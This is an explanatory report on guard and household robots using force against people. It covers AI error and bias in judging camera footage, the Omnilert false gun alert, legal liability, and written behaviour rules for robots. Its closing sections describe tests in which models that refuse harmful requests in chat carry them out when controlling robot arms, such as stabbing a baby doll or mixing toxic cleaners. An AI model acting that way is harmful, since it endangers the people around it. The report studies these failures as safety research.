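*As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (Jain, Calacci and Wilson, 2024) reports the test closest to a robot watching a front door. The researchers gave three language models still frames from 928 Amazon Ring home camera videos and asked whether a crime was happening and whether the police should be called. Human annotators saw a theft or break-in in 39% of the videos. For videos without a crime, GPT-4 recommended calling the police 12% of the time, Gemini 1.0 39% and Claude 3 Sonnet 43%. GPT-4's figure excludes the roughly four in five requests it refused.

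The answers were also inconsistent. Gemini never answered that a crime was happening, yet it recommended calling the police in nearly half of its responses. GPT-4 and Claude gave different kinds of answer to the police question for 77% of the videos on which they could be compared. Other things being equal, Claude was about as likely to recommend calling the police for someone waiting at the door as for someone breaking into the house.

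These error rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary visitors. Residents chose to post the videos on a neighbourhood app mostly about crime and safety, so even the harmless people in them may have looked unusual. The models are also several generations old.

*SmartHome-Bench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested slightly newer models on 1,203 home-camera videos, including some of burglars and bears. With a simple prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 81% of the abnormal events but also flagged about 42% of the normal videos, as calculated from the published scores. Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged only about 6% of the normal videos but missed three quarters of the abnormal events. More than half the test videos were abnormal, whereas nearly every day in a real home is normal, so even the better scores would mean mostly false alarms there.

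### Can newer models tell who is attacking?

Two tests from November 2026 seem to contradict each other. *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* (Mokhtari, Mancas and Vandenbulcke, 2026) tested whether AI systems could tell which of 799 clips a security operator would need to look at. The best system, a single model given both picture and sound, scored 0.968 out of 1 on a measure that accounts for both missed violence and false alarms. *A3Bench* (Baker, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 model configurations on 2,683 clips, most of them showing aggression, and the best configuration answered only 47% of the questions correctly.

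The tasks explain much of the difference. Mokhtari and colleagues tested whether a system could recognise violence or danger, mostly in films and online videos where it was obvious. Baker and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions about who did what to whom, in clips that averaged less than six seconds. Overall, the models labelled 37% of victims and 32% of bystanders as aggressors. A robot that defends people needs to identify the attacker as well as recognise the fight, because otherwise it may restrain the victim and leave the attacker free.

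The models also misjudged harmless scenes. When Baker and colleagues asked four of the stronger models whether behaviour was socially appropriate, most judged no more than 60% of the non-aggressive clips correctly, while guessing would have given 50%. In *Federated Learning for Video Violence Detection* (2025), by contrast, models that were unsure about crime footage tended to label it as normal. The bias seems to depend on the footage and the question, so a developer can't assume that a model that is cautious in one test will be cautious in a home.

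The best-known model in Baker and colleagues' test, GPT-5.1, scored 41% and is about a year old. Most of the others were small models that anyone can download. The strongest models available now would probably do better, but nobody appears to have published their results on this test. More computation does not always help, since one model did worse in a version that reasons at length before answering (39%) than in its standard version (47%).

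### Who gets flagged by mistake?

A low average error rate can hide a much higher rate for some people. After allowing for what happened in each video, the time of day and other factors, Jain and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Gemini recommended calling the police less often in neighbourhoods with more white residents. The models had not received the location, so they must have responded to something in the pictures that correlated with it. The skin tone of the person on camera had no such effect, so a developer who tested only for bias by skin tone would have missed the problem.

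*FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested eight models on 1,505 photographs of faces, asking, among other things, whether the person posed a security threat or looked suspicious. Nobody can tell this from a face, so the right reply was nearly always "cannot tell". On the legal questions, GPT-5.2 gave the right reply 86% of the time and Llama 3.2 Vision 7%. The average differences between racial, gender and age groups were about one or two percentage points.

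Such small differences can still matter a lot when flags are rare. On healthcare questions, one model gave unfavourable answers about 0.9% of Black people and 0.1% of Asian people. The gap is less than one percentage point, but the first rate is nine times the second. If a guard robot's mistakes showed the same ratio, it would be nine times as likely to grab a harmless person from one group as from the other.

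### The bag of Doritos

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School in Maryland when software from Omnilert flagged him as possibly carrying a gun. According to a timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), the alert came at 7:04 p.m., and safety staff reviewed and cancelled it within two minutes. The principal missed the cancellation and reported the alert at 7:17, and the first police officer arrived six minutes later. According to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, four teenagers allege in a lawsuit filed in November 2026 that officers pointed guns at them, handcuffed them and searched them.

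Maryland's inspector general for education found that the position and movement of Allen's hand, not just the bag, had triggered the alert. According to the Baltimore Banner, the inspector general concluded that the software showed no bias because it analyzes objects and does not use race. Allen's grandfather disagrees. Error rates can still differ by race, since lighting and contrast can affect some people's images more than others'. Settling the matter would require counting false alerts by group.

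The inspector general's figures also show how few alerts are serious when real threats are rare. Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts it passed on to the schools over two years required a call to the police. If both figures describe the same stream of alerts, fewer than 1 in 2,500 of the original flags led to a necessary call. The other flags were not all plain errors, since some involved replica guns or objects worth a closer look.

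The lawsuit alleges that the software gave a 90% probability that Allen had a gun. If so, the score may have measured how closely the image resembled a gun, but it can't have been a good estimate of the chance that a pupil at that school was armed. A robot that used force on the basis of such a score would make the mistake in the worked example above.

In November 2025 police found no threat after another alert at nearby Parkville High School, according to the AI Incident Database's *Students Relocated After AI Reports Possible Gun At Parkville High* (2025). Omnilert also faces a lawsuit because its software allegedly failed to detect the gun that killed a 16-year-old girl at a Nashville school in January 2025. Making the software less sensitive would prevent some false alerts, but it could also make the software miss more guns.

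### What a camera can't settle

A robot cannot see some of the facts that decide whether a person is an attacker, such as whether a friend climbing in through the back window has permission. Entering the ordinary way is also weak evidence that a person is harmless. Catalano found that, among burglars who got into occupied homes without force, 18% were let in by someone inside and nearly 4% used a key.

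Former partners are a particularly hard case. Current or former partners committed 31% of the violent burglaries, about the same share as strangers. A man who opens the door with his old key may have come to collect his clothes, as agreed, or to hurt the woman who lives there. The robot may recognise his face but be unable to determine why he has come. A list of welcome visitors would help only if she could remove him and he could not add himself again.

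A man carrying out a television may be stealing it, may own it, or may wrongly believe that he owns it. Courts sometimes need days of evidence to settle such claims. Police with a search warrant may break down a door before dawn, shouting and carrying guns, much as armed robbers would, and robbers sometimes pretend to be police. The robot could phone the police to check. Until it has an answer, it should keep out of the way unless someone is being hurt.

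Even people find it hard to tell play-fighting from a real fight. Mokhtari and colleagues let their human annotators answer "Unsure" when they couldn't tell. Sound helped their AI systems a little, and the annotators relied on sound or speech in most of the violent clips, but children at play also scream. Unlike someone watching a recording, a robot can ask whether everyone is all right. It shouldn't treat silence as proof of an attack or of safety, since someone with a hand over their mouth can't reply.

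### Would a person do better?

A robot doesn't have to fear for its life, so it can move closer, turn on a light and look again when a frightened householder may have to decide at once. It also doesn't get tired, so it will check the hundredth false alarm as carefully as the first, which a human guard may not.

Waiting to check again can greatly improve the odds. Suppose the robot in the first example runs a second check on everyone it flags, with the same error rates, and its mistakes in the two checks are unrelated. It now flags only 1 harmless person in 10,000 and still catches about 90% of attackers, so about 90 in 100 of its flags are right instead of 9. If only 1 arrival in 50,000 is an attacker, about 15 in 100 are right. The improvement also depends on new evidence. Another look from the same dark corner would probably repeat the first mistake, but asking the visitor's name or calling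 the owner might correct it.

The available comparisons between models and people are mixed. In Baker and colleagues' test, 34 volunteers answered 83.5% of their questions correctly, far ahead of every model, though they gave only 170 answers in total. Mokhtari and colleagues used clearer clips, and their best systems came close to the human annotators, one of whom agreed with the official labels 98% of the time. Jain and colleagues thought residents would recommend calling the police about harmless visitors less often than Gemini and Claude did, but they did not test this.

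All these people were watching videos in safety, and someone woken by breaking glass would probably do worse. Nobody appears to have measured how often householders mistake harmless people for attackers, so it is too early to say whether robots are safer or more dangerous than householders. At Kenwood, human reviewers corrected the software within two minutes, but another person still sent the police.

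Robots' mistakes may also be harder to contain than those of a nervous householder, who endangers only the visitors to one house. If an update made guard robots treat a hand near the hip as a sign of a gun, every robot with that update could make the same mistake on the same evening, although the developer could also correct them all at once.

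## Who answers in law when a robot uses too much force?

Suppose a woman goes on holiday and gives a neighbour a key so he can feed her cat, but forgets to tell the household robot guarding her house. The robot mistakes him for a burglar, pins him against the kitchen wall and breaks his wrist. He had permission to be there and threatened nobody. He can't sue the robot, so he has to find a person or company responsible for what it did.

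A man gripped by a household robot may have claims against its owner, anyone who was steering it and the company that made it. Which claims succeed depends largely on why the robot gripped him.

### The owner

Battery is intentional harmful or offensive contact with someone who has not agreed to it. In most American states, the owner only has to intend the contact or know it is practically certain. She doesn't have to intend an injury. If the woman chose a setting that makes the robot seize any stranger who comes in, she intended the grip, and she is liable for the broken wrist even if she expected a bruise at most. Having burglars in mind is no defense, because someone who means to seize one person and seizes another is still liable.

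Battery is harder to prove if she left the robot on its factory settings and did not know it could grab anyone. The neighbour would then have to show negligence, meaning that she failed to take reasonable care and that this caused his injury. His evidence is fairly good, because she invited him, knew the robot was on guard, and could have switched that mode off in a minute. His case would be stronger if the robot had grabbed a visitor before.

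Other legal models would require less proof. *Liability in robotics* (Mitchell, 2018) describes a study by the US Chamber Institute for Legal Reform, a business group, which suggested that courts might treat robots like employees or pets. Employers must pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, even if the employers were not at fault. In many American states, dog owners must pay for a bite even if the dog had never bitten anyone before.

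Treating a robot like an employee is awkward because a robot is not a legal person and can't commit a wrong for which its owner could be liable. A court would have to ask what a careful human guard would have done in the robot's place. Treating the robot like a pet avoids that problem, but the case for holding owners liable without fault is weaker for robots than for dogs, because the injured person can also sue the robot's manufacturer.

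The owner's insurance may determine whether the neighbour gets any money. Ian Stewart, a product liability lawyer writing for CLM, thinks a homeowner's policy might cover a visitor injured by a robot, but warns that many policies neither expressly cover nor exclude such injuries. Home insurance also commonly excludes injuries the policyholder intended, so the neighbour's lawyer may prefer to argue negligence even if battery would be easier to prove.

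### Can the owner rely on self-defence?

The owner probably could not avoid liability by arguing that she could lawfully have held a burglar. Nobody was at home to be in danger, so she would have to rely on the right to protect property. Under the American Restatement of Torts, people who use force to protect property generally bear the risk that the visitor had a right to be there, unless the visitor caused the mistake. She would probably be liable even if she had been in the kitchen and had grabbed him herself.

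If she had been asleep upstairs, she could argue that the robot was defending her, but she had no belief about this visitor that could excuse the mistake. England's more lenient rule on honest mistakes would not help her against the neighbour's claim either, because the House of Lords held in 2008 that in a civil case the belief must also be reasonable.

Arguing that the robot chose the force doesn't help her. If the robot was her instrument, its force counts as hers, and she must justify all of it, including the part the software selected. If the robot's choice was independent, she may not have committed battery, but the court will then ask whether she was careless to leave such a machine on guard. Self-defence would therefore help her mainly if the man really had been attacking her and nothing milder would have stopped him.

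### The person at the controls

Now suppose the robot sent live video to a teleoperator, who pressed a "hold" button. The operator intended the contact, so the neighbour has a straightforward claim for battery, even if the software set the strength of the grip. If the software started the grip and the operator failed to stop it, the claim would be for negligence. A court would then look at the delay on the video link, how many robots the operator was watching and whether the stop button worked.

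The neighbour would normally sue the operator's employer, which has more money and is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work. The employer may itself have been negligent, for instance by giving operators too little training. Companies that use outside contractors are harder to sue, because they are often not liable for the contractors' mistakes. The museum in Xiangyang, for example, blamed an operator who worked for another company.

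The neighbour may not know that an operator was involved. According to CLM, 1X's Neo works on its own roughly 60–70% of the time, and a teleoperator helps with the rest. The robot's logs may be the only record of who was in control when the wrist broke.

### The manufacturer in American law

An injured person in the United States can usually bring three kinds of product liability claim against a manufacturer. The neighbour has a manufacturing defect claim if the robot differed from its intended design, for example because it had a faulty force sensor. To prove a design defect in many states, he must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. He could point to a hand that slips before it breaks a bone, or to a guard mode that only films and calls for help.

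He could also claim that the manufacturer failed to warn buyers that the robot can't reliably tell guests from burglars. Stewart thinks failure to warn may be the easiest of the three claims to bring now. But the neighbour never saw the manual, so a better one might not have helped him, and the design claim suits his case better.

Advertising can also affect liability, because a company that sells a robot as a bodyguard can hardly argue that seizing a stranger was an unforeseeable misuse. Unitree's advice to stay two to three metres away would be a weak defence for the same reason.

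These rules are harder to apply to robots that learn after the sale. Stewart asks what the "design" of such a robot is, and Mitchell notes that American product law generally concerns defects present at the time of sale. One answer is that the manufacturer decided before the sale to let the robot's behaviour change without a fixed limit on its grip, and that this decision was part of the design, whatever the robot learned later.

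The neighbour may also have to work out which company to sue, since different firms may have supplied the body, the AI model and the software that connects them. Stewart expects long disputes over logs, sensor data and which version of the model was running. Still, American juries have been willing to hold robot makers liable. After an industrial robot arm killed Robert Williams in 1979, a jury ordered the manufacturer to pay his family $10 million.

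If the owner had installed a guard program from another company, the robot's maker would have a better defence. *Open Robotics* (Calo, 2011) proposed that Congress protect makers of open, general-purpose robots from lawsuits over what customers do with them, much as it protects gun manufacturers. Calo feared that lawsuits would otherwise push companies towards robots with a single function. That concern is reasonable for a machine that folds laundry, but there is little reason to protect a company that sells the guard function itself.

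The United States has no single set of rules for household robots. Product liability is mostly state law, and courts apply it after someone has been hurt. The federal Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek recalls of dangerous products, but it does not approve robots before they go on sale.

### The new European liability rules

In the European Union, the neighbour would not need to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective products and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), the new directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive continues to apply to robots sold earlier.

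A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Anyone who is injured can claim, so it doesn't matter that the neighbour never bought the robot. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider any ability it has to keep learning after it is sold. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

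Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. They lose this defence if the defect came from software they control, such as an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. They can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict that argument. The argument would be weak if a robot mistook a visitor for a burglar, because such mistakes are well known.

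The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. Once the neighbour has shown that his claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose the evidence it holds, including the robot's logs. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the robot was defective. If the technology makes a defect excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, the court must presume one as long as he shows that it is likely. The manufacturer may try to rebut either presumption. The family in Xiangyang would have been in a much stronger position under such rules.

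If the manufacturer is outside the EU, for example in China or the United States, the directive lets the neighbour claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, he can claim against the company that stored and shipped the robot. The manufacturer can't use its terms of sale to limit what it owes him, or pay him less because the owner chose a bad setting, although it may be able to recover some of the money from her.

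A guard robot can also be defective because it does too little. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider any failure to prevent damage if that is the product's very purpose. The preamble gives the example of a smoke alarm, and a robot sold as a bodyguard could fall under the same rule if it stands still during an attack. A manufacturer that wants its robot never to touch anyone would be wise not to advertise it as a protector.

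The directive is less clear about teleoperation. It covers digital services, such as a voice assistant, that a product needs to perform one of its functions, but it does not cover services in their own right. A court would have to decide whether a person steering the robot from an office is part of the product. The neighbour can bring an ordinary negligence claim either way.

The directive takes effect through national laws. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed its law in October 2026 and that it applies from 9 December. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that the Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament on 4 December. Until Austria has such a law, someone injured there generally can't rely on the directive against a private company. England is outside the EU and keeps its Consumer Protection Act 1987, which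 is based on the older European rules.

Claims against the owner or operator still depend on each country's law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that socialist and green members of the European Parliament called for new rules in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member argued that the EU's AI Act was enough.

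### European safety rules for machines that learn

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, is meant to prevent injuries. It applies from 20 January 2027 and, unlike a directive, needs no national law to put it into effect. An independent body must assess safety components that use machine learning and whose behaviour can change by itself, such as the part of a robot that detects a person and stops the arm. If a machine has such a system built in, the body must assess that system, but not everything the robot has learned.

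The regulation also requires that a self-learning machine not act beyond the task and space its manufacturer has defined, and that people be able to correct it at any time. Software that performs a safety function must be able to record data about its safety decisions, and that data must be kept for a year. The records are meant for the authorities, but they could also help to establish why a robot used force.

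It is unclear how far these rules apply in the home. The regulation excludes many electrical household appliances, which fall under other European safety laws. A manufacturer could argue that a humanoid robot for washing dishes is such an appliance, though the argument would be less convincing for a robot sold as a guard.

A reform agreed in May 2026 also took machinery out of the AI Act's directly applicable rules for high-risk systems (Ståhl and Romani, *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, 2026). It entered into force on 27 July (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026). The Commission has until August 2028 to add AI-specific safeguards to the Machinery Regulation. Ståhl and Romani object, on workers' behalf, that standards can't replace the missing legal duties in the meantime. The same objection applies to people who live with robots that the regulation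 covers.

### Could anyone be guilty of a crime?

An owner who orders a robot to break a neighbour's wrist commits the crime herself, because she is using the robot as a tool. In more likely cases, nobody intended any injury.

Under the Model Penal Code, people are reckless if they consciously ignore a substantial and unjustifiable risk. An owner who knew that the robot had already injured a postman and left it on guard anyway could be guilty of assault. An owner who forgot about the neighbour was at most negligent, because she should have noticed the risk but did not. Under the Code, negligently injuring someone is assault only if a deadly weapon was involved.

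In England, a conviction for inflicting serious injury generally requires that the defendant foresaw at least some harm. Germany is stricter: section 229 of its Criminal Code makes it a crime to injure someone through negligence. The forgetful owner could therefore be prosecuted in Germany, but probably not in England or in a state that follows the Model Penal Code. A teleoperator who honestly mistook the neighbour for an attacker could also be guilty of negligent injury in Germany if a careful person would have noticed the mistake.

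Prosecutors could also look at the people who designed the robot. Hörnle considers whether merely exposing people to a robot whose behaviour is hard to predict might be negligent. She thinks treating this as negligence may be reasonable when such robots first appear, but in the long run she prefers strict licensing and civil compensation, because fear of prosecution could hold back useful machines. Her argument is persuasive for a robot that carries laundry, but less so for one that a company has built to seize people, since the danger comes from the function the company is selling.

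Lawyers speak of a responsibility gap when a robot injures someone although nobody intended or foresaw the injury and everyone took reasonable care. *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence* (Kızılırmak, 2025) examines whether German law should accept some of the risks of useful autonomous systems, even if no one is then criminally liable. Hörnle summarises a proposal by Thomas Weigend to punish companies for harm done by their robots, but only if people acting for the company were at least negligent.

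Weigend's proposal would help when many employees each made a small mistake and prosecutors can't trace the injury to one of them. It would still leave nobody to punish when nobody was careless. That seems right, because punishment without fault would be unfair and the neighbour mainly needs compensation, which the European rules can provide even when nobody was at fault.

### Bans on arming robots

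Some rules are meant to prevent injuries by banning weapons on robots. In the United States, most of these rules concern drones. Section 363 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 forbids anyone to operate an unmanned aircraft "equipped or armed with a dangerous weapon" unless the head of the Federal Aviation Administration authorises it. A dangerous weapon is almost anything used for, or readily capable of, causing death or serious bodily injury, other than a small pocket knife. The civil penalty is up to $25,000 for each violation.

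Several states have their own bans on armed drones. Nevada makes it a crime to weaponise a drone, and Oregon makes it a crime to operate one that can fire a projectile or otherwise work as a dangerous weapon. Like section 363, these laws apply only to aircraft, so they don't cover a humanoid household robot, armed or unarmed.

A Massachusetts bill introduced in 2023 would have covered robots on the ground as well. It would have banned making, selling or operating a robot with a weapon mounted on it, with exceptions such as the military. It would also have banned using robots to threaten, harass or physically restrain anyone. The bill did not become law in that legislative session. North Dakota took a narrower approach in 2025, extending its harassment and stalking laws to cover people who use a robot to harass or stalk.

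Of these provisions, only the Massachusetts ban on restraint would clearly have applied to the robot that pinned the neighbour. A ban on weapons is hard to apply to a robot's own arms, which may be built for housework but strong enough to injure someone. Regulating what the robot does avoids this problem, but a complete ban on restraint would also stop a robot from pulling a toddler back from the road or pulling a strangler's hands off his victim.

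In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree pledged not to weaponise their general-purpose robots or the software that runs them, and not to help others do so. They also promised to review customers' plans where possible. The pledge is not a law and sets no penalty.

Unitree signed the pledge not to weaponise robots four years before advertising the H2-X as a bodyguard. The robot in the video carries no gun, so the company could argue that it has kept its promise. But the signatories worried that weaponised robots would harm people and damage public trust, and an unarmed humanoid that can punch a dent in a car door raises the same concern.

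## What do developers now tell robots about force, and do the robots comply?

The makers' pledge is about weapons. How a robot uses its mechanical arms depends partly on its written rules, in which a developer states how the robot or its AI model should behave. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* that roboticists dismissed the idea of such rules in 2009 because nobody could program a machine in English. Developers can now put English rules directly into the instructions of a language model that controls a robot.

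Developers wrote only a few of the published rules for physical robots, and those few give little guidance on defending one person against another. In tests from 2026, models that refused a harmful request in conversation often carried it out when they controlled a robot arm.

### Asimov's laws and the British principles

The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov set out three laws of robotics in a 1942 story. The first forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. If a guest is choking the owner's brother and the robot can free him only by hurting the guest, the robot breaks the first law whatever it does. The law of self-defence avoids this contradiction by treating attacker and victim differently.

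Asimov's second law requires a robot to obey people unless this conflicts with the first law, and his third requires it to protect itself unless this conflicts with either of the other two. That ranking fits actual law better because it puts the robot's own survival last.

In 2010 experts brought together by two British research councils drew up five principles for the people who design and use robots. One is that nobody should design robots solely or primarily to kill or harm humans, except in the interests of national security. The maker of a bodyguard robot could reply that the robot's primary purpose is protection, so the principle doesn't settle how much force it may use.

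### Google DeepMind's robot constitutions

Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind used software to write most of their rules, which they call robot constitutions. They started with ordinary pictures of homes and offices. For each picture, an AI model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, suggested a change that would make the scene risky, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator made it. Gemini then generated roles for the robot, good and bad instructions, and rules against the bad ones. One rule from the chainsaw picture is never to point a running chainsaw at a living being.

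The software then merged the rules, and could amend each one by generating a case in which that rule would fail. When the researchers applied this process to Asimov's first law, the software replaced the flat ban on injury with a duty to minimise harm, which would let a robot perform surgery. That duty might still not protect a victim who has several attackers.

The two picture-based constitutions that the researchers print never mention one person attacking another. Both tell the robot to avoid causing harm or distress and to seek help if a situation becomes unsafe. The longer one also tells it to obtain consent before performing any actions. Taken literally, that rule would forbid some rescues, as the Massachusetts bill's ban on restraint would have.

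Another constitution draws on an AI model's memory of 824 works of science fiction, and some of its rules are closer to the law. The robot must refuse harmful orders even from an authority figure, try to calm dangerous situations, and explore every option before "more drastic measures". It must not react violently to others without understanding them, or put observing ahead of intervening when someone's safety is at risk. These rules resemble the legal requirement that force be necessary, but they don't specify how much force the robot may use if calming people down fails.

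Sermanet and colleagues published these texts for research only. They don't recommend one constitution for all robots, because laws and customs differ, and they want people to review and edit the rules before using them.

To score a constitution, the researchers showed Gemini situations and instructions from a test set they called ASIMOV and asked whether each instruction broke the rules. They then compared its answers with people's judgements of whether the instruction was undesirable. They also simulated a compromised model to see whether the rules still worked when the model's values could not be trusted.

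| Rules given to the model | Agreement with people | Agreement when compromised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| 32 science fiction rules, amended twice | 85.8% | 78.9% |
| 128 picture-based rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The two scores in the last row average 84.3%, the best result the researchers report. The constitution used in that row is nearly 300,000 characters long, about the length of a short novel, but in normal use it scored less than three percentage points higher than Asimov's three sentences. Long rules helped much more when the model was compromised. The first row is not quite comparable with the others because, without a constitution, the model had to answer a vaguer question.

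Even with the best constitution, the model's judgments differed from people's on about one in eight instructions. Some errors came from applying a rule too literally. In a live demonstration, the model objected to cutting a banana because its rules protected fragile items.

### Rules written for chatbots

The best-known written rules come from companies whose models mainly answer questions and work on computers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the models behind its products should behave, including those that other companies reach through OpenAI's programming interface, so it can apply to a model connected to a robot. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour.

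In the February 2025 version of its rules for models, OpenAI (2025) explains that the highest-level rules mostly require models to avoid certain behaviour, including anything that could "cause direct physical harm to people" or violate laws. Neither users nor the companies that build on the models can override these rules. They are sensible for a chatbot, which never has to use force to protect anyone, but for a robot it would be unclear whether the ban on physical harm covers lawful defence, since OpenAI's summary of the rules makes no exception for it.

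OpenAI's usage policies bind its customers, not the model. The October 2025 version forbids using OpenAI's services for violence or to develop or use weapons. OpenAI could therefore cut off an owner who set up a robot to beat intruders, but probably only after finding out about it.

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It contains a few absolute bans, such as one on helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people, and otherwise relies on the model to weigh harms against benefits. The bans limit Claude's own actions and do not require it to stop other people, so it can always comply by refusing. This avoids the contradiction in Asimov's first law. But a robot running on Claude would have to rely on the model's judgement to decide whether to help the man being choked.

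Microsoft released a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026. The 37-page draft is meant to guide the development of models from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). It covers Microsoft's in-house models and bars them from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026).

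The shutdown rule matters most for a robot, because somebody must be able to stop it if it grabs the wrong person. But a robot that freezes may keep its hand closed around a wrist, so stopping it safely also means making it let go. Human control also does little to protect a woman if the person controlling the robot is her husband and he has told it to keep her indoors.

### What robot makers tell their customers

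Robot makers also set rules in their contracts, but for buyers rather than robots. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) for its home humanoid Neo permit "personal, domestic use only" and contain no rule about using the robot against people. Buyers must later accept separate terms of sale, which may contain further rules. The pre-order terms also limit 1X's liability to the $200 deposit, as far as the law allows, but a neighbour injured by the robot would not have agreed to that limit.

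Other makers limit where or how people may use their robots. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023) warn that its four-legged robot Spot is not intended for use in homes or near children, except as its documentation specifies. The Chinese humanoid maker UBTECH forbids military and terrorist use and requires those who deploy its robots to supervise the people using them. Unitree's request for "friendly" use of its bodyguard robot is much vaguer than either.

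Rules for an AI model also don't stop a person who takes over the controls from using the robot to hit someone. 1X advertises on its *NEO* product page that owners can steer the robot from anywhere in the world with a phone app and a virtual reality headset. Sermanet and colleagues propose a separate "safety brain" that would check commands from both a remote operator and the robot's main AI, but they have not built the whole system.

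### Recognising danger

To follow a rule about force, a robot must recognise a dangerous situation, refuse a bad order and control its body well enough not to hurt anyone by accident. Doing one of these well is weak evidence that it can do the others, and most tests measure only one.

Models do best when they only have to judge a written description. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduces a second version of the ASIMOV benchmark, built from American hospital injury reports. In one example, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The models had to name the most likely injury, judge how serious it would be and predict whether a proposed action would help.

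GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 recognised the most likely injury in an average of 92% of the written cases. They were worse at judging actions, where the top score was 74%. They also did worse with video, by 40 percentage points for GPT-5 and 27 for Claude. A home robot relies on its cameras, so the scores for written cases overstate how well these models would perform in one.

The researchers also asked for the last moment when a robot could still have prevented the injury. Gemini's answers were off by about 0.75 seconds on average, long enough for a toddler running toward the road to cover 1.5 metres.

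These models are more than a year old. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that a newer model for robots made significant gains in following safety instructions and in a test of how it behaves near people. Accidents are also easier to judge than fights in one respect, because a robot doesn't have to work out who started them.

### Refusing a harmful order

Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in writing also refuse them when controlling a robot (*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*). They gave seven models five tasks. One was to stab "the thing that's not the bread" when the other object on the table was a baby doll. The others were to put a can of compressed air on a burner, a screwdriver in a toaster and a battery pack in water, and to mix two cleaning products that give off toxic gas when combined.

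The models refused 73% of the time when a user asked for written instructions, but 19% of the time when they directed a simulated robot's grippers using images from its cameras. Giving them a list of the objects on the table made no real difference, so failure to recognize the objects can't explain the whole gap.

The results on a real two-armed robot were similar. Six models refused 18% of 612 trials in which they directed the grippers. Three of them also controlled the joints directly and refused 41% of those 252 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused none of its trials on the real robot, although it had refused every written request.

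Sun and colleagues found several reasons for this in the robot's records. Some models mistook the doll for a bag. Others read the labels on the cleaning products but poured them without working out what would happen. In three trials GPT-5.6 Sol recognised the doll and stabbed it, although it had always refused to in writing. This change in behaviour is worrying, even though stabbing a doll injures nobody. The models that did refuse were often unsure whether the doll was a real baby, which suggests they might refuse more often if a real person were in danger.

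Only 12 of the 214 safety refusals on the real robot came after it had started the task. The models seem to check for danger at the start and rarely afterwards. That would be a serious fault in a robot holding an attacker, because the robot must notice when the attack is over.

*Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (Grover, 2026) tested whether GPT-6 Astra would refuse harmful instructions while controlling a cheap robot arm. The model received three such instructions, including one to put a knife in a toy basket, five times each. It refused none of the 15 and completed four. The other 11 attempts failed because the arm was clumsy, so the model would probably have completed more with a better arm.

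Grover then showed the same model the pictures from the start of each trial and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. It declined all 15 harmful instructions and accepted all 15 harmless ones used for comparison. The model could evidently identify an instruction such as putting a knife in a toy basket as harmful. But the software controlling the arm prompted it only for the next movement, and the option to give up was meant for impossible tasks rather than harmful ones.

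Grover therefore suggests asking the model for a yes or no before the robot moves. This takes little effort and the result is encouraging, but 15 trials are too few to rule out a true refusal rate as low as about 80%. Grover did not run the check during live trials or compare it with reminding the model to act safely. A single question at the start would also miss dangers that arise later, such as a child walking up to the table.

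In simulation, language models also followed many orders to harm patients. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models with 270 harmful instructions for a medical robot, based on the American Medical Association's ethical principles. On average, the models complied with 54.4% of them. Azeem and colleagues had earlier found that every model they tested approved some harmful robot tasks, and the 2026 results show that newer models have this weakness too. Researchers have also defeated the safeguards of AI-driven robots in tests.

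A robot that may have to protect someone needs more than a high refusal rate. All the orders in these three 2026 tests were harmful, except for Grover's harmless comparisons, and no test included a case where the robot could lawfully use force on an attacker. A robot that always refused to touch people could therefore get a perfect score and still leave the brother to choke.

### Moving safely

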